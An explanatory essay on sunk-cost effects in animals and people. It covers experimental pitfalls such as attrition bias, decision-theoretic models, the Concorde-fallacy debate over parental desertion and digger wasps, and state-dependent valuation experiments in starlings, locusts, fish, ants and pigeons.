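# Sunk-cost behavior in animals and what it implies for learned agents

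## What a sunk-cost effect is and how to recognise one

Humans and other animals sometimes persist longer at a task, or value a reward more, because of what they have already put into it. Psychologists and economists call this the sunk-cost effect. Biologists call it the Concorde fallacy, after the supersonic airliner that Britain and France kept funding when it had no commercial future. They also use that name for explanations of animal behavior that appeal to past investment. Researchers have argued since the 1970s over whether animals other than humans show the effect. The question now extends to artificial agents, which also learn from rewards and costs.

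Suppose two mice are waiting for the same kind of food pellet. One accepted a delay of 15 seconds and has waited 5. The other accepted a delay of 25 seconds and has waited 15. Both have 10 seconds left and can leave at any time to look for food elsewhere. The numbers come from *Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions* (Redish, Abram and colleagues, 2022), which uses them for a single hypothetical subject on two different occasions.

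The seconds already waited are a sunk cost, which is something spent (time here, but it could be effort, energy or money) that no present choice can recover. A forward-looking agent, whose choices depend only on its present state and the expected consequences of its options, would treat the two positions alike. *Sensitivity to Sunk Costs Depends on Attention to the Delay* explains that every possible future includes the same sunk costs, so they cannot favor one future over another. A sunk-cost effect is a change in choice caused by the amount already spent when everything about the future is the same. The second mouse shows this effect if it is more likely to stay and nothing but the 5 and the 15 seconds accounts for the difference.

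### The same future, reached by different pasts

This test requires two different delays. On any one delay, every second a mouse waits also reduces the time remaining, so a mouse that grows less likely to quit as the food gets nearer provides no evidence of a sunk-cost effect. Comparing a 15-second wait with a 25-second wait when both have 10 seconds left holds the time remaining constant, while the time already waited differs (5 seconds versus 15). The same comparison works for effort. *Parametric shift from rational to irrational decisions in mice* sorts runs of lever presses by how many presses remained and how many the mouse had already made, then measures how often the mouse finished.

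Matching the time remaining is still not enough, because the animals themselves may differ. Ott, Masset and colleagues (2021), in *Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents*, give the example of an economist who queues for coffee on her way to work. How much she wants the coffee varies from morning to morning and changes while she stands in line, and she leaves if she no longer wants it enough to justify the remaining wait. The time she has already waited doesn't affect her decision. But when she has waited a long time, it is mostly because she badly wanted coffee to begin with, since on other mornings she left early or never joined the line. An observer who compared long waits with short ones, at the same distance from the counter, would find her more likely to stay after the long ones and might well conclude that she was honoring her sunk costs.

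Statisticians call this attrition bias, meaning that the cases still under observation differ systematically from those that dropped out. It applies to the two mice because a mouse that takes a 25-second offer probably wants the food more than one that takes a 15-second offer. Redish and colleagues deny that attrition explains all of their findings. In principle, an experimenter could avoid the problem by assigning the sunk cost at random and letting no animal drop out before it has incurred that cost, but this is hard to arrange when the animal is free to leave.

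### Why the steps already taken drop out

Reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies agents learning from reward, has standard terms for problems like this. A *state* is a description of the agent's situation that includes everything that affects what can happen next. In each state the agent picks an *action*, which leads, perhaps partly by chance, to a new state. With each step it receives a *reward*, a number that is negative when the step brings a loss. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state. The *value function* of a policy gives the total reward the agent can expect from each state onward if it follows the policy. Computer scientists call a problem with this structure a Markov decision process.

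For a waiting mouse the state can be as simple as *n*, the number of seconds left. The actions are to wait or to leave. Let each second of waiting cost *c*, let the food be worth *R*, and let leaving be worth zero for the moment. With no seconds left the mouse has the food, so the value is *R*. With one second left it is *R* − *c*, with two it is *R* − 2*c*, and in general

V(*n*) = *R* − *cn*.

The *k* seconds a mouse has already waited don't affect whether it should stay. If *R* is the value of the reward, *c* the value lost per second of waiting, and *n* the number of seconds left, a mouse that stays to the end finishes with *R* − *c*(*k* + *n*), and a mouse that leaves now finishes with −*ck*. The difference is *R* − *cn*, which doesn't depend on *k*.

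If a pellet is worth 12 and waiting costs 1 per second, the mouse that has waited 15 seconds of a 25-second delay will end the trial 13 down. It should never have started waiting, but it should now stay, because leaving would put it 15 down. So finishing a venture that should never have begun is not by itself a sign of a sunk-cost effect. The time already waited, *k*, remains irrelevant when we relax the model's simplifications. If leaving has some value *Q*, because other food is available, the mouse should wait whenever *R* − *cn* exceeds *Q*. If delayed rewards count for less, the discount depends on the seconds remaining.

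*Stochastic Model for Sunk Cost Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and colleagues, 2021) adds past spending to the agent's decision through one parameter, λ, which measures the strength of the bias. The biased agent treats quitting as if it carried a penalty of λ times everything spent so far, and continues whenever it expects a better payoff from continuing than from quitting with that penalty. Suppose the pellet is now worth only 9, so that waiting another 10 seconds is worth −1 and both mice should leave. With λ at 0.1, the model produces the pattern an experimenter hopes to detect, because the mouse that has waited 5 seconds values quitting at −0.5 and leaves, while the mouse that has waited 15 seconds values it at −1.5 and stays.

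The harm a sunk-cost bias does depends on whether the agent foresees it. In Kleinberg and colleagues' example, a slot machine pays $10 with probability one third, and the casino sells the first round for $3 and the second for $4. A forward-looking gambler plays once, for an average gain of 33 cents. A gambler with λ of one third who loses the first round counts quitting as a $1 loss, which is worse than the 67 cents a second round loses on average. This gambler therefore plays on after a first loss, and the overall result is an average loss of 11 cents. A gambler who has the same bias and knows it refuses even the first round, and so gives up a good bet. For agents that do not foresee their bias, the expected loss can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

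### What the agent is supposed to care about

All of this assumes that the value of a state doesn't depend on how the agent reached it. But a climber who wants to reach the summit on foot doesn't count arriving by cable car as success, even though the view is the same. Her utility function (the assignment of numbers to outcomes that represents her preferences) depends on the whole history, whereas the mouse's in the calculation above depends only on the food it gets and the time it spends from now on. An agent that disliked histories in which it puts time or effort into something and then gives up would not be making a mistake, given its preferences, by staying to the end.

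Any behavior maximizes some utility function over histories, such as one that assigns 1 to each history in which the agent acts exactly that way and 0 to every other. Learning that an animal or a machine maximizes some such function therefore tells us nothing about what it will do. The claim becomes informative when someone states in advance which outcomes the utility may depend on.

The Alignment Forum post *a simple toy coherence theorem* proves a small result about an agent moving between states in a deterministic world where only the final state has value. Suppose the agent can move from any state to any other at each step, but always stays where it is. It then chooses A over B when it is in A, and B over A when it is in B. Both choices can be optimal only if A and B are worth the same. This holds for every pair of states, so the policy is optimal only if the agent values all final states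 equally. The result no longer holds if intermediate steps can also have arbitrary rewards, because every policy is then optimal for some set of rewards.

The two mice are a similar case. If the only outcomes that count are food eaten and time spent, the mice face the same choice, and a rule that makes one wait and the other leave can be optimal only if waiting and leaving are exactly tied. If the outcomes also include "having seen a long wait through", the mice face different choices, and both can be choosing optimally. So an agent is coherent if its choices fit the expected value of a single stable utility function over a *stated* set of outcomes. A sunk-cost effect counts as an error only relative to such a set, which for animals biologists usually define as food gained per unit of time, or offspring.

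### Persisting with a task and preferring what cost more

The mice face an unfinished task, but past investment might also matter after a task is over, when someone must choose between two things and has invested more in one of them. *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014), a review of 98 measured effects of money already spent, distinguishes the two situations. In a progress decision, the agent chooses whether to invest more in an unfinished course of action or abandon it, and gets the full benefit only if it finishes. In a utilization decision, the agent chooses between available options, one of which took more money or effort to obtain, and can enjoy either without investing more. Someone who has bought a theater ticket and then receives a more tempting dinner invitation for the same evening faces a utilization decision. So does an animal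 that once worked hard for food associated with one signal and hardly at all for the same food associated with another, if it later gets to choose between the signals.

Older definitions of the sunk-cost effect don't clearly separate using a purchase from continuing an endeavor. Roth and colleagues point out that economist Richard Thaler's 1980 definition concerns how much people use what they have paid for, while Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer's 1985 definition concerns the tendency to continue an endeavor. The review by Roth and colleagues found sunk-cost effects overall, and it found that the effect on decisions about using a purchase (utilization decisions) weakens as time passes after the payment.

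Evidence about utilization decisions may not apply to progress decisions, or the reverse. According to Bogdanov, Devine and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing good effort after bad*, earlier work on mental effort had looked only at utilization decisions, with inconsistent results. One experiment found that people stuck with a product over a slightly better one if the original choice had taken more thought, but a series of direct replications failed. Bogdanov and colleagues studied progress decisions instead. Their 36 laboratory and 89 online participants chose whether to solve an arithmetic problem to advance a "project" with a stated chance of paying out. Some projects then required a second problem. People were far more willing to take on a problem when they had already solved one for the same project. The difficulty of the first problem made a difference only when the next was hard.

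Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot fully separate effort spent from time spent. Selection could also explain some of the reported effect. Participants reached the second decision only if they had agreed to the first, so the second-stage choices come disproportionately from moments when they were more willing to do arithmetic, and agreeing to a hard first problem probably takes more willingness than agreeing to an easy one.

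### When past cost should matter

Even a purely forward-looking agent will often behave differently after spending more, because the spending has changed its future or given it new information. In the notation above, past cost can legitimately affect its choices through *R*, *n*, *c* or *Q*.

In the simplest case, past investment changes the agent's state. A bird that has flown a long way for food arrives hungrier and benefits more from the next mouthful. A parent that has put most of a season into one brood may have little time left to raise another, and so less to gain by deserting. The essay *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* adds that past investment can change which options are open, and that switching to something new usually uses up resources. These are all facts about the present, so a proper description of the state would include them.

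Past cost can also carry information about how much remains. If a job always has a one-in-ten chance of being finished at the next step, the expected time to completion is always ten more steps, and the steps already taken don't help predict how many remain. The economist Preston McAfee and coauthors argue, in a passage the essay quotes, that this is a special case. More often the chance of finishing changes along the way. When it rises with each failed attempt, as in searching a fixed number of boxes for a key, a long effort means the end is near, which is a good reason to persist. When it falls, as with a phone call nobody answers, a long wait is a reason to give up sooner. In the waiting tasks, a tone signals the delay to the mice and rats, so the time they have already waited gives them little extra information about how much remains. In nature, past cost usually can be informative. Parents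 have already done more for an older nestling, and it also needs less from them before it can fly.

Finally, past effort can affect the decision to stay through *Q*, the value of going elsewhere. A forager that has had to travel far or work hard for its recent meals has evidence that its environment is poor. Leaving is then worth less, so it is sensible to stay longer with the food in hand. This can look exactly like a sunk-cost effect, since animals persist more after greater effort, but the effort matters as evidence about the alternatives. It would not affect the decision of an animal that already knew how rich its environment was.

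Researchers explain the animal evidence in four main ways. Some biologists expect natural selection to have removed the effect, since an animal influenced by investments it can't recover should leave fewer descendants than one that ignores them. Others argue that ordinary learning creates the effect, because an animal remembers a reward by how much good it did at the time, and food does the most good to an animal that is hungry or exhausted. A third group thinks valuing things by past investment is an adaptive rule that serves a forager well across the conditions it usually meets, even if it leads to poor choices in a particular experiment. Others argue, from the similar behavior of mice, rats and people in the waiting tasks, that animals share with humans a bias toward sticking with a commitment once they have invested in it.

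## The case that natural selection makes animals ignore past costs

Biologists first argued about past investment when they tried to explain why parents abandon their young. When two animals breed together, either can usually leave and try again with a new partner. In *Parental Investment and Sexual Selection* (1972), Robert Trivers tried to predict which one would leave. He defined parental investment as anything a parent does for one offspring that improves that offspring's chance of surviving and reduces the parent's ability to invest in others. This includes risk as well as energy, so a bird that fights off a predator has invested a lot even if it burned few calories, because it could have died.

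Trivers then compared how much each parent in a pair of birds has invested in the brood at each moment. Just after mating, the female has supplied eggs and the male only sperm. If he leaves, the female may raise some of the young without him, and if they all die, he has lost very little. Trivers concluded that the parent who has invested less so far is tempted to desert, especially if the gap is wide, because it loses less if the brood fails. The same reasoning served to explain why females usually provide more care, since a female has already put so much into her eggs that she has more to lose by stopping.

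Trivers thought that later in the season, either parent might gain by leaving first and putting the other in a "cruel bind", with too much invested to abandon the young as well. He illustrated this with two neighboring wren families whose chicks left the nest at the same time and got mixed up. All four parents fed all six chicks until one pair left to start another brood, and the other pair kept feeding the six. This is poor evidence that past investment matters, because the remaining pair may have stayed for the value of six nearly independent chicks, some of them their own, which could have been greater than that of a new brood.

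### The reply from future prospects

Richard Dawkins and Tamsin Carlisle answered Trivers in *Nature* in 1976, comparing his parent to the British government, which had kept paying for Concorde. According to a popular article reposted on Rave.ca, they argued that selection could favor desertion only by the parent with the most to gain from it, regardless of which parent had invested more. Coleman and Gross (1991), in *Parental Investment Theory*, credit Dawkins and Carlisle with the analogy but trace the phrase "commit the Concorde fallacy" to papers that Dawkins and other biologists wrote in the four years after 1976.

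Dawkins and Carlisle used a thought experiment to isolate the point, which Kokko and Jennions (2008) retell in *Parental investment, sexual selection and sex ratios*. A female can care for either her own newborn child or a newborn full brother. She has invested heavily in the child and not at all in the brother, but she is equally related to both. If her care would benefit both equally, she should be indifferent. Kokko and Jennions add that a parent's total investment in a brood can only go up, so a parent guided by past investment alone would never abandon a brood.

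Trivers did consider the future in *Parental Investment and Sexual Selection*, where he listed the chances of breeding outside the pair and the care the brood will still need among the factors that determine whether a parent benefits from deserting. His critics objected to counting the loss of past investment as a further reason to stay. Douglas Boucher raised this objection in a short 1977 paper, *On Wasting Parental Investment*. That same year John Maynard Smith, who had helped bring game theory into biology, published a model of desertion that did not include past investment.

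### Who leaves, in Maynard Smith's model

Each parent in the model either guards the eggs or deserts. Let P₀, P₁ and P₂ be the chance that an egg survives with no parent, one parent or two parents guarding it. A female who guards lays *w* eggs. One who deserts can put the energy she saves into laying more, so she lays *W*. A male who deserts has a chance *p* of finding a second mate, and the model assumes his second brood does as well as his first. The expected numbers of surviving young are then:

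| | Female guards | Female deserts |
|---|---|---|
| Male guards | Both get *w*P₂ | Both get *W*P₁ |
| Male deserts | Female gets *w*P₁, male gets *w*P₁(1 + *p*) | Female gets *W*P₀, male gets *W*P₀(1 + *p*) |

A combination is stable if neither sex would do better by changing its behavior while the other's stays the same. If the female guards, the male should desert when P₁(1 + *p*) is greater than P₂, meaning he gains more from the chance of a second brood than from helping with the first. If the male guards, the female should desert when *W*P₁ is greater than *w*P₂.

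Suppose a female lays 8 eggs if she guards them and 9 if she deserts, and that an egg has a 10 percent chance of surviving with no parent guarding it, 50 percent with one and 60 percent with two. If a deserting male has a 40 percent chance of mating again, he can expect 5.6 surviving young by leaving and 4.8 by staying, so he leaves. The female can then expect 4 if she guards and 0.9 if she deserts, so she stays. If the male's chance of mating again drops to 10 percent, he can expect only 4.4 by leaving, and both parents stay.

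In both cases the female has invested more in eggs than the male has in sperm. The male's decision changes because his prospects change, while this difference stays the same. Past investment could still affect his decision by changing one of the quantities in the table, for example if building a nest wears him out and lowers his *p*.

The model's weak point is that the modeler chooses *p*, the chance of remating. A deserting male can mate again only if he finds a free female, and the number of free females depends on what all the other parents are doing. Later models therefore calculate the chance of remating from the behavior of the whole population. This can change the prediction about which sex deserts, but past parental investment still does not affect the payoffs.

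### Why even a small bias should disappear

The argument for expecting animals to ignore past costs does not depend on this model. Two lineages of birds might behave identically except when past investment and future prospects favor different choices, in which case one lineage follows past investment and the other follows prospects. Prospects here means expected descendants, so the lineage that follows past investment leaves fewer descendants on average each time the two conflict. It never makes up the loss, because the lineages behave the same way in all other situations.

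The loss need not be large. If the bias reduces a lineage's offspring by 1 percent in each generation, the ratio of its numbers to its rival's falls to a hundredth of its starting value in about 460 generations. For a bird that breeds at a year old, that is less than five centuries.

For this to happen, the difference between the lineages has to be heritable, and the situations in which they differ have to come up often enough in the wild. The comparison also assumes that a bird can act on its prospects, but it has to estimate them from cues such as the size of its chicks, the date or its own hunger. If past investment is a good cue, a lineage that uses it may outbreed one that spends time and energy on estimating its prospects more directly. So the argument rules out selection making animals value past investment for its own sake. Animals might still use past investment to estimate their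 prospects, though those estimates may not be reliable in a laboratory.

### What is left of Trivers's argument

Kokko and Jennions examine two ways of restating Trivers's claim about females in terms of future payoffs. The first is that eggs take longer to produce than sperm, so a female takes longer to replace a lost brood and has more reason to protect the one she has. But every offspring has one mother and one father, so if 100 males and 100 females produce 100 broods in a season, the average male fathers one brood, however quickly he can make sperm. Males spend the time they save looking for mates. Kokko and Jennions show that if the time needed to produce eggs or sperm is the only difference between the sexes, males should stay longer with their young, because a male who leaves has poor prospects of finding another mate.

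The second restatement is that past investment changes the burden or benefit of further care. This can happen, as when young that have already had some care are closer to independence. But Trivers needed a reason for females in general to gain more than males from further care, and Kokko and Jennions do not find one. A female who has just produced eggs is likely to be in worse condition than her mate, which if anything makes further care harder on her. In many fish, larger females lay more eggs, so a female who spends energy on guarding grows less and lays fewer eggs later. Biologists use this to explain why males do the guarding in many egg-laying fish.

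Kokko and Jennions accept one general reason for males to provide less care, which is that a male is often less certain that the young are his. But this has very little to do with how much either parent has already invested.

Trivers's remarks about a parent deserted late in the season are sounder. *Parental Investment and Sexual Selection* notes that such a parent is more able to finish raising the young alone, which is a forward-looking reason for either sex to stay.

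Coleman and Gross go further and argue that the Concorde fallacy has no place in the theory of parental care. If a parent has a limited amount to invest over its life, investing more now leaves less for later broods, which makes the present brood more valuable by comparison. Past investment and expected benefits then necessarily vary together, as Sargent and Gross had pointed out in *Parental investment decision rules and the Concorde fallacy*. This complicates the many experiments on how hard birds and fish defend their nests.

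Coleman and Gross give an example of a past investment that should not affect later decisions. A male fish is deciding whether to drive a predator from his nest, which carries a 50 percent chance of being eaten. Before he acts, he should count that risk as an expected loss of half his future offspring. If he survives, he should ignore it when he next decides how hard to defend the nest. Only the energy he used still matters, because he no longer has it. An animal that defended its young more fiercely just because it had once risked its life for them would be committing the Concorde fallacy in the original sense.

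### The digger wasps

Four years after the reply to Trivers, Dawkins found a case that looked like the fallacy. He and the biologist Jane Brockmann studied the great golden digger wasp, *Sphex ichneumoneus*. A female digs a burrow, stocks it with katydids (insects related to crickets) she has paralyzed with her sting, and lays an egg that hatches into a larva that eats them. Sometimes a second female moves into a burrow that another has dug. Both are usually out hunting, so they can keep stocking it without meeting. Two females stock between 5 and 15 percent of nests, according to a 1980 study cited by The Newtown Bee, a local newspaper. When the two meet, they usually fight until one flees, and the winner keeps the burrow and every katydid in it.

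If the wasps considered only what they stood to gain, they should have fought longer over burrows with more katydids, regardless of which wasp had caught them. In *Do Digger Wasps Commit the Concorde Fallacy?* (1980), Dawkins and Brockmann found that the number of katydids a wasp had brought herself predicted how long she would fight, but the total number in the burrow did not. A fight ends when one wasp gives up, so its length shows how long the loser was willing to continue, and the loser was usually the wasp that had brought fewer katydids. In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), as quoted by the economics foundation FEE, Dawkins describes the wasps as fighting in proportion to their own investment rather than the burrow's "true value".

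Coleman and Gross (1992), replying to comments on their earlier paper, describe two wasps fighting over five katydids. One wasp brought two of them and the other brought three. Both are fighting for all five, but each fights as if the prize were only the katydids it brought. Like the two waiting mice, the wasps seem to have the same future but different pasts.

However, nobody assigned the katydids at random. A wasp that brought more may be a better hunter, and a better hunter may also be larger or stronger and able to fight for longer. Nine fights were over empty burrows, according to a caption from the paper reproduced on the blog Cunabulum. Neither wasp had brought katydids to those burrows, so the number of katydids cannot explain which wasp won.

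Dawkins and Brockmann themselves proposed that a wasp may be unable to tell how many katydids a burrow contains, although her behavior can reflect how many she has brought. If so, her own catch is useful evidence of the total. If rivals bring two katydids on average, regardless of how many she has brought, a wasp that brought two should expect four in the burrow and a wasp that brought three should expect five, so it makes sense for the second wasp to fight longer. But this reasoning does not justify fighting in strict proportion to her own catch, because a wasp that has brought nothing should still expect to find two.

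Earlier work on the same species gives the explanation some support. Maynard Smith (1996) recalls that Brockmann and Dawkins's first model of how these wasps share burrows predicted their behavior badly, because it was based on the assumption that a wasp knows whether another is already using the burrow. This gave biologists a separate reason to think that the wasps know little about the burrows they enter. But it does not show that a wasp cannot judge a pile of katydids when she is standing next to it. An experimenter could test this by adding katydids while both owners were away and seeing whether the wasps then fought for longer.

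Other biologists thought the wasps were making no mistake even if they knew exactly what was in the burrow. Fagerström's *Maternal Investment, Female Rivalry, and a Fallacy* (1982) rejected the Concorde interpretation. Coleman and Gross's explanation is that a wasp that has caught three katydids has used up more of her time and energy, so she can expect less from future nests and has more reason to fight for this one. Scientific American's *Wasps aren't objective when it comes to fighting* reports something similar in another kind of wasp, whose older females fight especially hard for large hosts.

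In the digger wasps, though, the katydids in one burrow represent only part of a female's work that summer, so the wasp with three katydids there may have done less work overall than her rival. A shorter future also doesn't explain why the total number of katydids made so little difference, since a wasp with few chances left should still fight harder for a full burrow than for a nearly empty one. Limited perception is a better explanation for that small difference.

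Both explanations reconcile a forward-looking account of animal behavior with a result that seems to contradict it. That is reasonable as long as an experimenter can check the proposed limit or cost. Otherwise a biologist could explain away any apparent sunk-cost effect by supposing that the animal lacked some information.

### Are people worse at this than other animals?

The psychologists Hal Arkes and Peter Ayton reviewed the animal evidence in a 1999 paper subtitled *Are Humans Less Rational Than Lower Animals?* They found no unambiguous case of the Concorde fallacy in any animal other than humans. In every apparent case, including the wasps, past investment could have been a proxy for something about the future.

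Arkes and Ayton also argued that young children do better than adults. Much of their evidence came from versions of a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had given to adults in 1981. Of the adults asked to imagine arriving at a theater and finding that they had lost their $10 ticket, only 46 percent said they would pay $10 for another. Of those asked to imagine losing a $10 bill before buying a ticket, 88 percent said they would still buy one. Both losses leave a person with the same amount of money and the same choice. Adults seem to add the price of the lost ticket to the cost of seeing the play, which then looks too expensive. The youngest children in the studies that Arkes and Ayton cite were about as willing to pay after one loss as after the other.

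This is evidence that the children paid less attention to an irrelevant past cost. It is weaker evidence about persistence, because the past cost in this problem makes adults skip the play, whereas the usual sunk-cost effect makes them carry on. A child could treat the two losses alike and still refuse to abandon a half-finished tower of blocks.

Arkes and Ayton proposed that adults do worse than children and wasps because people learn a rule against waste and apply it too widely. The rule is useful when something can still be saved, such as food that will spoil if nobody eats it, but people also follow it when the money is gone whatever they do. In a question that Arkes and Catherine Blumer used in 1985, people imagined that they had bought nonrefundable $100 and $50 ski trips for the same weekend and expected to enjoy the $50 trip more. Slightly over half chose the $100 trip, which makes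 sense if they felt that giving it up would waste more money. On this view, young children have not yet learned the rule well enough to misapply it, and other animals do not learn such abstract rules at all.

Later studies of children have found conflicting trends with age. Paul Klaczynski and Jennifer Cottrell found in 2004 that sound answers to sunk-cost problems became more common as children got older, the opposite of what Arkes and Ayton's explanation predicts. Kinga Morsanyi and Simon Handley's 2008 study of children between 5 and 11 favors Arkes and Ayton, because the older children gave more answers that followed a misleading rule of thumb on a set of reasoning tasks that included sunk costs.

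Experiments with rodents challenge the claim about animals more directly. The rodents persisted more when they had already waited or worked longer, even though the same amount of waiting or work remained. Some of these results may reflect the attrition bias that Ott and colleagues described. If any of them hold up, a rule against waste cannot be the only source of the effect. Such a rule could still explain why people choose the more expensive ski trip, but the rodents' behavior would need an explanation that doesn't require them to have an idea of waste.

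## The case that animals learn to value what cost them more

A starling that hasn't eaten all morning gains more from a pellet of food than one that has just eaten. Alex Kacelnik, a biologist at Oxford, and his colleagues think this can explain why animals sometimes prefer rewards they worked harder to get, without assuming that animals have any concept of waste. In their view, an animal that finds food remembers how much the food benefited it at the time, and later chooses based on that memory, even if it is no longer hungry or tired. They call this state-dependent valuation learning, where "state" means the animal's own condition.

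*Testing cognitive models of decision-making* (Kacelnik, Vasconcelos and Monteiro, 2022) starts from Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 remark that a thousand ducats mean more to a pauper than to a rich man. Bernoulli did not consider what happens when the pauper becomes rich. If animals work out what they want afresh each time they choose, only their present condition should matter, but if they learn from experience what things are worth, their condition when they learned it may matter more.

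### How the same food can leave different memories

Let √*x* be the benefit to an animal of having energy reserves of *x*. The square root is only an illustration. What matters is that the curve flattens, so that each extra unit of energy does less good than the one before. An animal with reserves of *x* that eats *f* units of food gains

√(*x* + *f*) − √*x*.

With reserves of 1, three units of food are worth √4 − √1 = 1.00. With reserves of 9, the same three units are worth √12 − √9, or about 0.46. Even four units are worth only about 0.61 to the well-fed animal, which would need seven to gain 1.00. So if an animal finds three units at one place when hungry and four at another when full, it will remember the first place as better and keep going back there, losing a unit of food each time.

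An animal that remembered the amounts and worked out their benefit when it chose would never make this mistake, because four units do more good than three at any level of hunger. If both places supplied three units, it would have no reason to prefer either.

Work matters in this account because it uses up energy. Suppose an animal starts with 5 units of energy and makes either a short trip that burns 1 unit or a long one that burns 4. At the end of either trip, the animal gets 3 units of food and a light comes on, in one color for the short trip and another for the long one.

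| | Reserves when the light comes on | Reserves after eating | Benefit of the food | Benefit of the whole trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short trip | 4 | 7 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| Long trip | 1 | 4 | 1.00 | −0.24 |

The long trip leaves the animal worse off than when it set out, but the light at the end comes just before a larger improvement. If the animal credits each light only with what happens after it comes on, it will value the long trip's light more. If it credited each light with the whole trip, it would prefer the short trip's light. The account needs two assumptions, a flattening curve and a memory that leaves out what the animal lost before the light came on.

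### Starlings that prefer the costlier color

*Cost can increase preference in starlings* (Kacelnik and Marsh, 2002) tested whether starlings come to prefer what they worked harder to get. On some trials a starling had to make 16 one-meter flights before it could peck a key (a small disk that lights up), and on others it had to make only four before pecking a key of another color. Both keys delivered the same food. When the experimenters later offered the two colors together, with no flying required, most of the birds preferred the color that had followed 16 flights.

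This is a sunk-cost effect, but it doesn't show that energy was the reason. Sixteen flights also take longer than four, and a starling may find them more unpleasant for reasons unrelated to its energy reserves.

Marsh, Schuck-Paim and Kacelnik (2004), in *Energetic state during learning affects foraging choices in starlings*, changed the birds' hunger directly. Twelve wild-caught starlings learned about one color when short of food and about another after eating. They earned the same food equally often from each color, but later preferred the one they had met when hungrier. This supports the mechanism proposed to explain why past costs matter, although hunger itself is not a sunk cost, since the birds had not spent more to obtain one color than the other.

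The next experiment, in *State-dependent learning and suboptimal choice* (Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2005), measured how much extra delay starlings would accept from a food source they had met when hungry. During training, the birds met one source only when they had already eaten, and it always delivered food after 10 seconds. They met the other only when hungry, and its delay was 10, 12.5, 15 or 17.5 seconds, depending on the treatment. At equal delays, the birds strongly preferred the source they had met when hungry. The preference weakened as that source became slower and disappeared at 17.5 seconds, so having met a source when hungry offset about 7.5 seconds of extra delay.

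A bird that picks the slower source loses out, because it gets the same food later. The starlings' hunger at the time of the test did not affect how strongly they preferred either source. Kacelnik and colleagues still think the rule probably serves animals well in the wild.

In these experiments, the starlings preferred the slower food source even though they knew the delays. Pompilio and Kacelnik established this from the birds' pecking, because a starling waiting for food pecks fastest around the time it expects the food to arrive. This ruled out the possibility that the hungry birds remembered 15 seconds as shorter than it was.

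### How a memory becomes a choice

A starling that picks a source it knows is slower can't be ranking the two sources by delay at the moment of choice. Kacelnik and colleagues propose that when two options appear together, the bird prepares a response to each independently and acts on whichever is ready first, without comparing them. A starling that meets a single option usually responds faster the more it values that option. When it meets two, it therefore usually picks the one with the higher stored value, but not always, because response times vary from one occasion to the next.

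If the options race, a bird should respond faster when it has a choice than when it has only one option, because a slow response to one option loses to a faster response to the other and is never recorded. If the bird instead deliberates between the options, choosing ought to take longer. The same sort of selection makes long waits misleading in the waiting tasks. Among the studies that Kacelnik and colleagues cite, four found faster responses in choices and two found no difference. The researchers know of no study in which having a choice slowed the animals down.

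A cached value is one that an animal stores in advance and uses without recalculating the consequences. The race model shows how cached values could produce choices that look like the result of comparing options. The model doesn't depend on where the values come from, so its success is not evidence that hunger or effort raised them.

### Locusts, fish and ants

If this kind of learning simply follows from how animals register benefits, it shouldn't require a brain as complex as a bird's. *Locust research could tell us why Elvis preferred peanut butter sandwiches* (2006), a news article, describes an experiment in which Lorena Pompilio, Kacelnik and Spence Behmer gave locusts peppermint-flavored grass when they were hungry and lemon-flavored grass when they were less hungry. The locusts later behaved as if peppermint were better. When the experimenters swapped the flavors, the preference reversed,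 so it did not come from a natural liking for peppermint.

In 2009, Justine Aw and colleagues reported the same pattern in banded tetras, a small freshwater fish. The fish learned that two colors led to identical food, one after a longer time without eating and the other after a shorter time. They preferred the color they had learned when hungrier, whether or not they were hungry during the test.

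These experiments changed hunger. In *Greater Effort Increases Perceived Value in an Invertebrate (Lasius niger)*, Czaczkes, Brandstetter and colleagues (2018) changed effort instead, using black garden ants. The ants reached a feeder along a vertical or horizontal runway in one setup, and over a rough or smooth surface in another. In a post for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Czaczkes explains that the two foods were equally sweet and nutritious, but one smelled of rosemary and the other of lemon. After many visits, the ants chose between the smells at a fork. Seventy percent chose the smell from the vertical runway, and 63 percent chose the cue that went with the rough surface.

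Ants mark routes for their nestmates with pheromone, and they generally lay more of it for food they value more. The ants also laid 47 percent more pheromone for food at the end of the vertical runway and 28 percent more for food at the end of the rough one. But an ant might also mark a difficult route more heavily because nestmates would otherwise have trouble following it, so the choices at the fork are better evidence of how much the ants valued the food.

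Another result is hard to explain by energy use. When ants had to remember one turn to reach a feeder, they laid up to 29 percent more pheromone than for an identical feeder that required no learning, though remembering a turn probably uses almost no energy. A foraging ant also carries most of the food it collects back to the colony, so the food's value depends less on the forager's own energy reserves than it does for a starling. Czaczkes and colleagues suggest that ants track a more general state than energy, one that can be good or bad and that food improves. On SPSP's site, Czaczkes compares this state to mood, which a reward lifts more when it starts low.

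### The rival account from pigeons

Psychologists had already proposed an explanation of this kind for pigeons. Clement, Feltus and colleagues (2000), in *"Work ethic" in pigeons*, trained eight birds to peck a white circle, once on some trials and 20 times on others. Two colors then appeared. Pecking one brought food after six seconds, and pecking the other brought nothing. The birds saw one pair of colors after a single peck and a different pair after 20. Once they chose correctly at least 90 percent of the time, they had 20 more training sessions.

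When the experimenters then offered the two food colors together, the pigeons chose the one that had followed 20 pecks in 69 percent of trials. They should have had no preference if they cared only about what each color led to. Between the two colors that had never brought food, they chose the one from the 20-peck trials 84 percent of the time. Clement and colleagues attribute this second result to value transfer, in which a worthless signal gains some value from appearing next to a good one.

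They explain the main result by within-trial contrast. Pecking 20 times is unpleasant, so the color that follows brings a greater improvement than a color that follows one peck, and the bird values it for that improvement. Suppose food always leaves a pigeon at 10 on some scale of how good it feels. If one peck leaves it at 6 and 20 pecks leave it at 3, the colors mark improvements of 4 and 7.

In both contrast and state-dependent valuation, an animal values a reward by the improvement it brings, but the theories differ on what improves. In within-trial contrast, food restores the animal to a roughly constant mood, so anything unpleasant beforehand, such as a delay, a disappointment or a boring task, raises the food's value. In state-dependent valuation, the improvement is in the animal's energy, measured along the flattening curve, so only something that uses energy or leaves the animal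 hungrier raises the food's value. Hunger is both unpleasant and a shortage of energy, so both theories predict the results with starlings, locusts and fish.

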